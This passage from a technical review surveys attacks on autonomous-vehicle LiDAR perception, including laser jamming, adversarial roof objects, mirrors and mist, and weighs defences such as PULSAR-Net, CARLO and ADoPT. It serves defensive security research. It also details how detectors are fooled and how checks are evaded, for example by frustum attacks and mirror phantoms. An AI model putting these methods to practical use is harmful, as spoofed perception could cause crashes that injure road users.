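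All of these are research demonstrations on sensors and vehicles the researchers controlled. The road tests assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. Sato and colleagues warned companies developing highly automated vehicles before publishing. They noted that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own protection, but they couldn't include Waymo's sensors in the 2023 measurements because the company doesn't sell them. The results are therefore good evidence about the commercial sensors tested, but weaker evidence about any particular robotaxi fleet.

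### Recovering the scene from the full waveform

For each measurement, a LiDAR records how the received light varies over time, finds the strongest peak and usually discards the rest. During a flooding attack, the strongest peak is generally a false pulse, but the recording often still contains the true echo. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) presents PULSAR-Net, a network designed to recover that echo.

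The method depends on sensors that take several measurements at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses reach every receiver at the same moment. The true echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. PULSAR-Net labels every moment in the recordings as background, true echo or attack. If W is the set of recordings and M is 1 wherever the network finds an attack pulse and 0 elsewhere, the cleaned version is

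$$\hat W=W\odot(1-M)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The software then takes the strongest remaining peak as the distance.

Yoshida and colleagues trained the network on simulated recordings made from KITTI and nuScenes scans. With five simultaneous measurements, it placed 86 per cent of nuScenes points and 90 per cent of KITTI points within half a metre of their true distance. Subtracting the average of the simultaneous recordings recovered 38 per cent of nuScenes points and 30 per cent of KITTI points.

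Detection needs a very high share of correct points. With one measurement at a time, PULSAR-Net still recovered 68 per cent of nuScenes points, but PointPillars scored only 0.9 mAP. With five measurements, PointPillars scored 63.3 mAP, against 69.9 without an attack. CenterPoint recovered less fully, scoring 58.7 against 72.7 without an attack.

The physical test used a near-production sensor that takes 96 measurements at once and can output the full recordings. The researchers labelled 3,106 vehicles in 700 scans. With CenterPoint, reconstruction brought back 92 per cent of the erased vehicles in stationary scenes and 73 per cent in driving scenes, at speeds up to 30.5 km/h. The required IoU was 0.4, so some of the recovered boxes may be fairly inaccurate. (The set-up describes five stationary sequences, but the table of results covers four.)

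More than a quarter of the erased vehicles therefore stayed missing while the car was moving. There is no attack-free recording of the same drives, so some of those vehicles might have been missed anyway. Yoshida and colleagues also didn't count how often reconstruction created false objects during the drives. An attacker who could send a different pattern to each receiver would defeat the method, but would have to aim several beams, each about a millimetre wide, at a moving sensor. The tests didn't cover interference that enters through the electronics, as in PhantomLiDAR.

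PULSAR-Net processes about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for driving. Yoshida and colleagues would switch it on only after a separate system raises an alarm. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, and Yoshida and colleagues put its detection rate at 90 per cent or more at cruising speed. The vehicle would still need to slow down or find a safe place to stop.

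### A chip that checks two fingerprints

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, strengthen the fingerprint without adding more pulses. Their sensor chip is designed to vary both the gap between two pulses and their relative strength. For shot k, it accepts a pair of echoes only if

$$|\Delta\hat t-\Delta t_k|\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\hat r-r_k|\le\epsilon$$

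Here Δt_k and r_k are the time gap and strength ratio of the two pulses the sensor sent, the symbols with hats are the values it received, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so a true echo keeps the same ratio. If the sensor sends pulses in the ratio 5:3, two equally strong false pulses fail the ratio check even when their gap is right.

The indoor test used a pedestrian 40 metres away and the original high-frequency attack. Every measurement failed without the new check, but with it 73 per cent were correct and the pedestrian reappeared in the point cloud. This kind of check can only reject false pulses, so the sensor still has to pick out the true echo. A saturated receiver can't measure the ratio properly, so the pixel may end up empty.

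Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice, with the laser at two different strengths, and applied the check to the stored data after the attack. The chip has not yet performed the check with paired pulses in a single shot. The team also didn't test the adaptive attack, which already matches the gap almost every time on current sensors. Against that attack, nearly all the protection would have to come from the strength ratio, and an attacker who varied the strength of the false pulses might sometimes match that too.

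Relay attacks are harder to stop because an attacker who records the sensor's own pulses and sends them back, as Petit and colleagues did in 2015, reproduces the correct gap and ratio. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that stopping these attacks would require an additional defence.

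## Tests with shaped, reflective and drifting objects

Pulse fingerprints don't stop an attacker who puts an object in the scene, because the echoes from the object are the sensor's own pulses. The attacker needs no timing circuit and can leave before the car arrives. However, the object can change only the pixels whose rays it intercepts or redirects, and the attacker must choose its shape, material and position in advance.

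### Designing a shape through a simulated scan

Cao, Xiao and colleagues introduced the LiDAR-Adv attack in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The attack starts with a cube-shaped mesh of small triangles and moves their corners until Apollo 2.0 no longer detects the object. Adv-LiDAR, the laser attack on Apollo, is a different method that Cao and Xiao also worked on.

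To find out which way to move the corners, the software simulates a scan. It takes the laser directions from a real road scan and computes where each ray first meets the mesh. If b_i is the original distance on ray i and t_i(V) is the distance to a mesh with corners V, the new distance is

$$R'_i=\min\left(b_i,\;t_i(V)\right)$$

where t_i is infinite for a ray that misses. Because this distance changes smoothly as a corner moves, the software can trace the detector's error back to the shape. If a ray hits the centre of a triangle, for example, pulling one corner 9 centimetres closer in the direction of the ray brings the measured point 3 centimetres closer.

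Because Apollo's grid again blocks the gradient at cell boundaries, Cao and colleagues optimise against a softened point count. A point three tenths of the way from one cell's centre to the next adds 0.7 to the first count and 0.3 to the second. The shape then solves

$$\min_V\; P(V)+\lambda\left(\sum_i\sum_{q\in N(i)}\lVert\Delta v_i-\Delta v_q\rVert^2+\beta\sum_i\lVert\Delta v_i\rVert^2\right)$$

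P is Apollo's confidence at the object's location, Δv_i is the movement of corner i, and N(i) is the set of its neighbouring corners. The first penalty makes neighbouring corners move together, which keeps the surface smooth enough to print, and the second limits the total change.

In simulation, the attack hid a 50-centimetre object in 32 of 45 combinations of position and angle, and a 75-centimetre object in 23 of 45. With a black-box search, the counts were 28 and 16.

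For the physical test, Cao and colleagues optimised one shape for many positions and angles, printed it and drove past it with a 64-beam LiDAR. Apollo missed the object in all 36 recorded scans, whereas it detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18. This is good evidence that the attack still works when the object is printed and scanned by a real sensor. But the scans show one object in one place, and Apollo missed even the plain box a third of the time.

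### Roof cargo that hides the car below

An attacker can do more harm by hiding a whole car. Tu, Ren and colleagues designed a single object that hides many different cars from a detector when placed on their roofs (*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, 2020). The object starts as a rounded mesh with 162 vertices and can be up to 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre high.

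For proposed boxes with confidence s and an overlap IoU with the true box, the optimiser minimises

$$L_{adv}=-\sum \mathrm{IoU}\cdot\log(1-s)$$

counting only proposals for which both values exceed 0.1. A proposal with a confidence of 0.9 contributes 1.84 if its IoU is 0.8 but only 0.46 if its IoU is 0.2, so the optimiser concentrates on the well-placed boxes.

At 20 metres, an object of the maximum size would cover about 11 columns and 7 rows of a 1024-column range image with rows 0.4 degrees apart. The pixels showing the car keep their true distances, so nearly all the evidence for it remains. The detector misses the car because of the extra points above it.

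Tu and colleagues optimised the shape on KITTI's training cars and tested it on 6,544 others, counting a car as hidden if no box reached an IoU of 0.7 on the bird's-eye map. The object hid 77 per cent of the cars from PIXOR, which records only whether each cell contains a point. It hid 58 per cent from PointPillars and 32 per cent from PointRCNN. When Tu and colleagues gave PIXOR pillar features instead and kept the rest of the network the same, it became much harder to attack. Pillar features therefore helped against this object, although they had made PointPillars very fragile when an attacker moved points by centimetres.

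An unaltered couch on the roof also hid 23 per cent of cars from PIXOR, and moving the points on its surface by at most 3 centimetres raised this to 69 per cent. For a canoe, the rate rose from 27 to 60 per cent. PIXOR probably missed these cars largely because KITTI contains few cars with roof cargo. Retraining PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs cut the attack's success rate from 77 to 14 per cent, even when Tu and colleagues optimised a new object against the retrained network.

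Despite the paper's title, all these results are simulated. The shape could exist, but nobody built one for the study.

### The rooftop object on newer detectors

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the rooftop experiment on five detectors with several alternative loss functions in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*. They define attack success as the share of average precision lost, not the share of cars hidden. The table gives this share for 3D boxes on KITTI.

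| Detector | Plain rounded object | 2020 method | Better of two new losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.3% | 36.3% | 44.3% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 22.4% | 37.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 7.0% | 32.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 12.7% | 17.5% |

The plain object accounted for more than half of the loss on three of the five detectors. On PV-RCNN, it did more harm than the shape the 2020 method had optimised.

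Part of the loss may also be harmless. On the bird's-eye map, which ignores height, PointPillars lost only 23.6 per cent. A detector that draws one tall box around both a 1.5-metre car and a 1-metre object gets a 3D IoU of at most 0.6 and fails the test, although a planner could still locate the car from that box.

Cheng and colleagues then placed the objects in scripted scenes in the CARLA driving simulator. When a car cut in ahead, PointPillars' mAP was 0.61 with nothing on the roof, 0.58 with the plain object and 0.33 with the best optimised one. They report only detection scores for these scenes, so the results don't show whether the following car would have braked.

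Cheng and colleagues also printed one object, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They present this as confirmation that simulated attacks transfer to hardware, but they give no success rate or number of scans. This demonstration is weaker physical evidence than the 2019 drive-by test.

### Mirrors that add and remove objects

A mirror doesn't have to exploit a particular neural network, because it makes the sensor itself measure the wrong distance. If a beam travels a distance d_LM to a mirror and then d_MS to another surface, and returns the same way, the sensor records

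$$r'=d_{LM}+d_{MS}$$

in the direction it originally fired. A mirror 5 metres away that reflects the beam onto a wall 4 metres from the mirror creates a point 9 metres away, behind the mirror. A false laser echo usually replaces a farther distance with a nearer one, but a mirror can do the opposite.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) hid a 50-centimetre traffic cone 4 metres in front of a parked test car by standing a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror between the two. The cone vanished from the point cloud at all four angles they tried, and the car's software marked the space as free.

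An upright mirror can convincingly replace a cone with open road in the range image, whereas laser removal leaves a hole or speckle. With the sensor 2.2 metres high and the mirror 3.5 metres away, a beam that hits the mirror 30 centimetres above the ground reflects down to the road about 55 centimetres in front of the mirror. The sensor records a point the same distance behind the mirror, where the beam would have met the road if the mirror and cone had been absent.

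Yahia and colleagues mounted up to six 30-centimetre mirror tiles at a corner to create a phantom object. Autoware, running the CenterPoint detector, labelled the reflection from two tiles "unknown". It detected a car with 65 per cent confidence with four tiles and 74 per cent with six. In a driving test at 8 km/h, the software stopped for the phantom. It braked late and abruptly when the mirrors were at 30 degrees, and stopped well before the turn when they were at 60 degrees.

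This is the most complete physical test of an object attack covered here, because a physical reflection made a real car stop. Yahia and colleagues did not optimise the attack against the detector. They don't say how many of the autonomous runs failed to produce a phantom, and they didn't let the software drive towards the hidden cone.

Yahia and colleagues report rear-end collisions only in the CARLA simulator, where they added a cluster of false points to each scan using formulas fitted to their measurements. They did not remove true returns on the same rays. Collisions occurred in all three mirror settings they list, but this also depends on how the simulated car behind reacts.

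### A mirror sheet that looks like a car's shadow

A mirror lying flat on the road reflects the beam away from the sensor, leaving a gap in the ground points. A car also leaves such a gap behind it. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) found that some detectors report a car from the gap alone.

They optimised a trapezoid with near and far edges a and b and length l by counting how often PointPillars reported a false car at distances d_i between 7 and 17 metres:

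$$S(a,b,l)=\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[C(d_i,a,b,l)>\tau\right]$$

C is the detector's confidence and τ is its threshold. This requires only the detector's outputs. The smallest of the best shapes was 5 metres long and about 1.5 metres wide.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested materials on five real sensors at up to 14 metres. A mirror sheet removed between 96 and 100 per cent of the road points on average. Infrared-absorbing cloth worked on the VLP-16, but on three of the other sensors it removed less than 10 per cent of the points at most distances. An attacker therefore can't assume that dark or absorbing material will work.

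In the AWSIM simulator, a perfect version of the sheet fooled PointPillars almost every time between 11 and 21 metres. SECOND was vulnerable from 8 to 23 metres, while PointRCNN never reported a car. For the road test, the researchers kept a real LiDAR still and recorded 50 scans at each distance:

| Distance to sheet | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
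| SECOND | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The physical attack therefore works over a much shorter range than the simulated one, which Kobayashi and colleagues attribute to real-world noise. The attack also becomes more fragile with distance, because the sheet covers fewer rows of the range image. With 64 beams spread evenly over 45 degrees and a sensor 1.73 metres high, a 5-metre sheet covers only one or two rows at 20 metres. The detection threshold was only 0.1, so planning software that ignored low-confidence detections might discard some of these cars.

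The weakness comes largely from KITTI's labels. Of the 28,242 cars that Kobayashi and colleagues counted, 332 have no LiDAR points inside their boxes, because annotators could also use camera images. A detector trained on such cars learns that a patch without points can contain a car. The sheet did not fool versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft, whose labels cover only objects with LiDAR points. When Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI in a similar way and retrained the detector, the attack became much less effective.

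### Mist and smoke inserted through a range image

Zheng, Liu and colleagues, in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, recorded real mist and smoke around a car with a 32-beam LiDAR. They sprayed the mist at four pressures and at distances of 2 to 8 metres from the car. They then trained a generative network to produce short sequences of similar point clouds.

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack itself in software. They attached the generated clouds to cars in KITTI and nuScenes scans. They then projected each scan onto a range image, keeping only the nearest point at each pixel as usual, so that the mist hid the parts of the car behind it. Finally, they converted the image back into points, because none of the detectors they attacked reads range images alone.

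The detectors missed between 76 and 95 per cent of the cars they had found before, but these figures depend heavily on the settings. In the main test, mist on two sides of each car hid 87 per cent of cars from one detector, TED. Mist on a single side or corner hid 55 to 61 per cent. Raising the vertical tolerance, which controls how far above or below a laser ray a mist point may lie and still count as visible, from 0.001 to 0.004 increased success from 73 to 87 per cent.

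Zheng and colleagues vary these settings to make the attack stronger rather than to match the density of the mist they measured. Their range image also treats every droplet that returns an echo as opaque, while a real pulse may pass through thin mist and still reach the car. The recordings make the shape of the clouds realistic, but the success rates are weak evidence of how well a sprayer would work on a road.

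### When a wrong detection becomes dangerous driving

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, altered the detector's output in a driving simulator rather than using mirrors or meshes. They made detected objects vanish, appear, move or flicker, then recorded how automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control responded.

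On a simulated highway, hiding the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to a collision in 27.3 per cent of runs. The braking system treated the car as a new object when it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, in which time a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 17 metres. A phantom obstacle caused emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs. When detections flickered, the controllers alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4 per cent of runs.

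None of the 720 runs without injected errors ended in a collision, so the errors clearly contributed to the collisions in the other runs. The exact rates are less reliable, because the figures reported for the error-free runs conflict. Emergency braking was supposed to start when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and it started in 6.1 per cent of those runs, but the shortest time to collision reported for them is 1.6 seconds.

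Ganiuly and colleagues also tested changes to the controllers. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. This rule works best against brief phantoms, and most of those that triggered braking had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. But the mirror sheet fooled PointPillars in at least 49 of 50 scans at 10 and 15 metres, so the rule would delay braking only slightly.

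Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced highway collisions from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent and lengthened journeys by 6.8 per cent. This works when a car disappears briefly from the detector's output. Ganiuly and colleagues acknowledge that controllers can't fully compensate for long disappearances, and a car that is never detected produces no unstable detections for the controller to react to.

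## Checks that look for physically impossible detections

Several defences leave the detector unchanged and test its output before the vehicle's controllers act on it. They compare each reported box with the raw scan, or with earlier scans, and reject objects that could not have produced those measurements. Ganiuly and colleagues observe that most defences against LiDAR attacks work inside the perception software, and that their designers implicitly assume the defences will usually succeed. Retests of the best-known checks cast doubt on that assumption.

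### CARLO: counting the beams that went through

Sun and colleagues designed CARLO to catch fake vehicles that exploit the occlusion weakness they had found. It uses two tests to check whether laser beams have passed through a detected vehicle.

The more thorough test computes the share of free space inside a detected box. The software divides space into cells 25 centimetres on each side and initially marks them all as occupied. It then traces each beam from the sensor to its return and marks every cell along the way as free. For a box B with |B| cells, the share is

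$$f_B=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c\in B}FS(c)$$

where FS(c) is 1 if cell c is free and 0 if it isn't. A box 4 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high has about 690 cells. If beams cross 100 of them before stopping at the near side of a car, f is 0.14. If nothing solid is there and beams cross 600 cells, f is 0.87.

Sun and colleagues computed f for real vehicles in KITTI's training scans and for 600 simulated fakes. The two sets of values did not overlap, even when the researchers allowed for inaccurate boxes. But the test took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a spinning LiDAR typically takes to complete a scan.

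The faster test only counts returns. It takes the wedge of space that the box occupies as seen from the sensor, and computes the share of the wedge's returns that come from behind the box:

$$g_B=\frac{N_{behind}}{N_{front}+N_{inside}+N_{behind}}$$

The following invented examples all have 2,000 returns in the wedge:

| Detected box, 6 m away | In front | Inside | Behind | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
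| Real car in clear view | 40 | 1,900 | 60 | 0.03 |
| Real car mostly hidden by a van | 1,500 | 440 | 60 | 0.03 |
| Fake with 60 points | 40 | 60 | 1,900 | 0.95 |
| Fake with 200 points | 40 | 200 | 1,760 | 0.88 |
| Fake with 1,500 points | 40 | 1,500 | 460 | 0.23 |

The hidden car passes because the van's returns count as being in front of it.

This test takes about 5 milliseconds per box, but its g values for real and fake vehicles overlapped once the boxes were slightly inaccurate, because returns from the ground distorted the counts. CARLO therefore runs this test first and uses two thresholds to accept boxes with a clearly low g and reject those with a clearly high g. It runs the free-space test only on the rest. The average time was 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle, which suggests that only 3–4% of boxes needed the free-space test.

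On KITTI, CARLO cut the mean success rate of Sun and colleagues' black-box attack from around 80 per cent to 5.5 per cent. The remaining fakes evaded CARLO mainly because the detector had drawn their boxes inaccurately, which shifted f and g towards the values for real vehicles. PointPillars' AP on cars of moderate difficulty was 76.9 without an attack, 56.7 under attack and 78.6 with CARLO. AP with CARLO was higher than without an attack because CARLO also removed some of the detector's own mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a vehicle.

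At most 0.5 per cent of the boxes that CARLO rejected were real vehicles, and all of those vehicles were at least 40 metres away. Each test scan contained one fake, so this is roughly one real vehicle rejected every 200 scans, or every 20 seconds at ten scans a second.

### Where CARLO's assumptions fail

Sun and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add at most 200 points, but later laser attacks have added more than 6,000. Their adaptive attack was also a weak test because it could only rotate and shift a fixed pattern.

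*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) reports that KITTI's labelled cars produce an average of 2,040 returns at 5 to 10 metres but only 117 at 25 to 30 metres. An attacker with 200 points can therefore match the point count of a typical car at 30 metres. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton and colleagues) reports that CARLO did little better than guessing on 200-point fakes at that distance. An attacker could make a fake car appear far away and then approach, so that the tracking software already treats it as a moving vehicle by the time CARLO can recognise it as fake.

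Attackers can also use CARLO to hide real cars. False points behind a car raise g, which can make CARLO reject the car. Hallyburton and colleagues hid more than 40 per cent of the objects they targeted at 50 metres this way, using 200 randomly placed points. An attack with a real laser may succeed less often, because a car at that distance fills only a few dozen laser directions, and a sensor that reports one return per beam could not record 200 false points there.

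Small objects are also harder to check. Hau and colleagues found that the values of g for real and fake pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The free-space test didn't separate them either, because a pedestrian's box is so small that f was usually zero, even after the researchers thinned the pedestrian to 60 points.

### Looking for a shadow

Shadow-Catcher checks the space behind a detected object's bounding box for the empty region, or shadow, that a solid object would leave. Hau and colleagues identified shadows for 597 of 607 labelled objects in 120 KITTI scans.

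The software finds the sides of the shadow by drawing lines from the sensor past the outermost corners of the box. If the sensor is at height H, and an object of height h has its far edge d metres away, similar triangles give the shadow's length:

$$\ell=\frac{d\,h}{H-h}$$

With a sensor 1.73 metres high, a car 1.5 metres high whose far edge is 8 metres away has a shadow 52 metres long. The formula doesn't work for an object as tall as the sensor, so the software also needs a maximum shadow length. It checks only the part of the shadow within 20 centimetres of the ground, because tall objects farther away can produce returns higher up in a real shadow.

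Real shadows still contain a few stray returns, mostly near their edges, so the software weights each return by its position. Let u run from 0 at the near end of the shadow to 1 at the far end, and v from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side. The anomaly score for T returns then simplifies to

$$\text{score}=\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}2^{-(u_i+v_i)/\alpha}-m}{1-m},\qquad m=2^{-2/\alpha}$$

where α controls how quickly the weight falls. If α is 0.5, for example, a single return halfway along the shadow and halfway to its side gives a score of 0.2, which is the threshold that Hau and colleagues chose. A single return on the centre line immediately behind the object gives the maximum score of 1.

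An attacker could therefore make a real object look suspicious with one well-placed point. To prevent this, Shadow-Catcher clusters the returns in a suspicious shadow. The number and density of the clusters help it distinguish a fake object, whose supposed shadow is full of road returns, from a real object whose shadow an attacker has added points to. Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need at least 200 points to make a real object's empty shadow resemble a fake's.

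In tests on 600 scans with a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead, Shadow-Catcher detected 94 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9 per cent of real objects. Average processing times ranged from 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. The Shadow-Catcher paper reports a 2.17-fold speed-up over CARLO, but the comparison is with CARLO's slow test alone. Shadow-Catcher took about 20 milliseconds on average to process a fake car, longer than CARLO's overall average of 8.5 milliseconds.

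These results depend on accurate boxes. Hallyburton and colleagues object that the original test used KITTI's true boxes instead of a detector's output, and that Hau and colleagues tuned the settings on the test data. Without those advantages, Shadow-Catcher did worse even against ordinary fakes. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* also reports that adding Shadow-Catcher with the recommended threshold lowered PointPillars' AP on unattacked scans from 72.3 to 50.6, though looser thresholds avoided that loss. Hau and colleagues limit the method to about 10 metres, because beyond that an attacker with 200 points could also produce a convincing shadow.

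### Judging a car piece by piece

*Exorcising ''Wraith''* replaces fixed rules with a small network called the Local Objectness Predictor. Early fakes had too few points for their distance, but a simple density threshold would also reject partly hidden cars. The network therefore learns from examples how point density varies with distance.

The software divides the scene into pillars one metre square. For each pillar, a network predicts whether the points belong to a real object, using each point's position, intensity and distance from the sensor. By default, the software rejects a detected box unless more than half of the pillars that overlap it are classified as real.

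In most tests across three kinds of attack, the predictor removed at least 70 per cent of fake cars. It also slightly raised AP on unattacked cars. In a simulator running Apollo 6.0, it reduced the success rate of Sun and colleagues' attack from 54 per cent to zero and added about 9 milliseconds per scan. It also eliminated false emergency stops, though only two had occurred in 15 trials without it.

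An adaptive attacker with full access to both networks succeeded more often. The success rate against PointPillars was about 45 per cent without the predictor and 13 to 22 per cent with it, depending on the version. Against PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, the rate fell from about 9 and 13 per cent respectively to between 3 and 7 per cent. These low rates are weak evidence of protection because the attack seldom succeeded on those detectors even without a defence.

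The paper also reports that the best earlier defence removed fewer than 30 per cent of the fakes. This comparison may be unfair to CARLO, because the paper applies CARLO's two tests separately, each with a single threshold, and describes the free-space test as counting cells that contain points, not cells that beams have crossed. The attacks again used at most 200 points. A fake with a realistic number of returns for its distance would not violate the relation that the predictor learns.

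### Retests against the frustum attack

The frustum attack places false points in line with a real car, which removes much of the evidence that these checks need. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points 5 to 16 metres behind the real car and tested three defences: CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and SVF, a modified detector that Sun and colleagues also designed. The table shows how many otherwise successful attacks still worked against each defence.

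| Defence | Detectors | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | three LiDAR, four camera-LiDAR | 92.3% to 100% |
| Shadow-Catcher | PointPillars | 91.0% |
| Shadow-Catcher | four camera-LiDAR | 57.8% to 90.5% |
| SVF | PointPillars | 90.3% |

Shadow-Catcher's best result came with Frustum PointNet, where it stopped 42 per cent of attacks but also rejected 97 per cent of real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE, a defence that compares camera and LiDAR data, but argued from its design that it would fail too. In a separate test, a tracker that rejects implausible jumps between scans accepted eight of ten false positions. The Local Objectness Predictor came later.

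CARLO's failure follows from its formulas. In one example, the real car had 238 returns and the fake behind it had 20. If another 10 returns came from beyond the fake, g would be 10/268, or 0.04, because the real car's returns count as in front of the fake. The free-space test would find little free space in the fake's box, since most beams stop at the real car.

Some of the false points may lie on beams that had already hit the car, but CARLO doesn't check for this.

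### Comparing a scan with earlier ones

A fake object also has no history when it first appears. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses this in a check called 3D-TC2. A network called MotionNet processes the previous 20 scans, about one second of nuScenes data, and predicts what each cell of a bird's-eye map should now contain. 3D-TC2 then finds the most common predicted category among the cells each detected box covers. If the detector reports a car where that category is background, 3D-TC2 flags the car as a possible fake.

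In tests on 362 scans, each with one fake object about 8 metres ahead, 3D-TC2 flagged 98 per cent of the fake cars that PointPillars or SECOND had detected. It took about 24 milliseconds per scan. It flagged only 57 per cent of fake pedestrians with PointPillars and 47 per cent with SECOND. With PointPillars it also flagged 95 per cent of fake cyclists, but it would probably flag many real cyclists too, because MotionNet correctly labelled only 1 per cent of the cells in boxes around nearby cyclists in unattacked scans.

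Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, compare the points themselves, without using a detector's boxes. Their software estimates how points move from one scan to the next by minimising

$$L=\alpha L_{Chamfer}+\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the moved points match the next scan. In the second, v_i is the estimated movement of point i, w_ij is a weight, and M_ij is 1 if points i and j belong to the same cluster. This term keeps an object's points moving together. Without it, false points in the new scan can pull real points towards them.

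ADoPT uses these movements to combine ten earlier scans into a prediction of the current one. It merges the prediction with the actual scan, groups nearby points into clusters, and discards every cluster that contains a predicted point. Any large enough cluster that remains has no counterpart in the earlier scans and may be fake.

Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with CARLO and 3D-TC2 on nuScenes. The table gives the share of scans in which each check raised an alarm. Dense fakes had up to 200 points and sparse ones up to 64.

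| Check | No fake | Dense car | Dense cyclist | Dense pedestrian | Sparse car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47–48% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 17–21% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 53.5% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 16–20% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 84.2% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% dense, 9.3% sparse | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 85.4% |

CARLO raised alarms almost as often when no fake object was present as when one was, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a fake. This may be partly because Sun and colleagues had tuned CARLO on KITTI's 64-beam scans, whereas nuScenes uses a 32-beam LiDAR.

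ADoPT did best overall, but its figures are probably optimistic. Cho and colleagues compared detection and false-alarm rates to choose separate cluster settings for dense and sparse fakes, but nobody would know in advance which attack a real car will face. Even a 4.5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean 27 alarms a minute at ten scans a second. ADoPT also took 2.1 seconds per check, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds but kept only about 87 per cent of the original detection accuracy.

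Most of ADoPT's failures involved fake objects that touched real ones and so joined their clusters. Cho and colleagues consider these failures fairly harmless because the vehicle must avoid the real object anyway, but a fake attached to a parked car could extend into an otherwise clear lane.

A bigger gap is that 3D-TC2 and ADoPT were tested only on fakes that appeared in a single scan after a series of clean ones. In ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues simulate attacks on real driving sequences, where a fake that persists from scan to scan could acquire a history. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points immediately so that they never enter the history. This might also make the software keep rejecting a real car that has just emerged from behind a lorry, because the car's points would never enter the history either.

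Mirrors raise the same difficulty. Yahia and colleagues list temporal consistency checks among the usual defences against spoofing, but a phantom from fixed mirrors can persist for many scans. The phantom's first appearance might be the only evidence a check can use.

### Why these checks miss hidden objects

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the Local Objectness Predictor can only remove boxes from the detector's list. If D is the set of detected boxes and V is the set that passes the check, then

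$$V\subseteq D$$

These checks can reduce the number of false objects but not missed ones, and every real object they reject is another miss. If a laser, a mirror or an object on the roof prevents the detector from reporting a real car, the car isn't in D, so it can't be in V. The software needs a detected box to measure free space, draw a shadow or count the pillars' votes, and it has none for that car.

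3D-TC2 has more information, because MotionNet can still predict a car after the detector stops reporting it. In the 3D-TC2 paper, You and colleagues expect their approach to detect an object that disappears abruptly, but not one that an attacker has hidden from the start. The matching step they tested begins with detected boxes, so catching a disappearance would also require matching from predicted objects to boxes. ADoPT doesn't need boxes, but it looks for points that appear unexpectedly, and Cho and colleagues leave object-removal attacks to future work.

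*Exorcising ''Wraith''* treats hiding attacks as less practical because the attacker must place an object in advance and may be able to use it only once. In later tests, lasers hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR on a moving car, which weakens this argument. These laser attacks leave holes or scattered false distances in the range image, so a check for hidden objects would have to start from the scan itself.

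## Using the range view to make a detector harder to fool

CARLO rejects boxes after the detector outputs them, so the detector still accepts sparse fakes. Sun and colleagues also tried to correct the detector by giving it the range image. They argue that in this image, a partly hidden car appears next to the object hiding it, while a fake made of a few dozen points appears as scattered pixels. A network that has to use the range image should therefore learn to reject the fake.

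The geometry in this argument mostly holds. It is much less certain that training teaches a network to use that geometry, and the first experiments suggested that it doesn't.

### What a fake looks like in the range image

Suppose a van 8 metres from the sensor hides part of a car at 15 metres. On a bird's-eye map with 16-centimetre cells, the van and the car are about 44 cells apart. In the range image, pixels that record about 8 metres are next to pixels that record about 15, so a network can check within a small neighbourhood of pixels whether something nearer covers the missing part of the car. If an attacker forges one corner of a car at 6 metres with nothing in front of it, the pixels where the rest of the car should be record the distance to the road or a wall instead.

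This cue is imperfect because laser beams also pass through the windows of real cars. A very dark van might also return no echo, leaving empty pixels where the network needs to find a nearer object.

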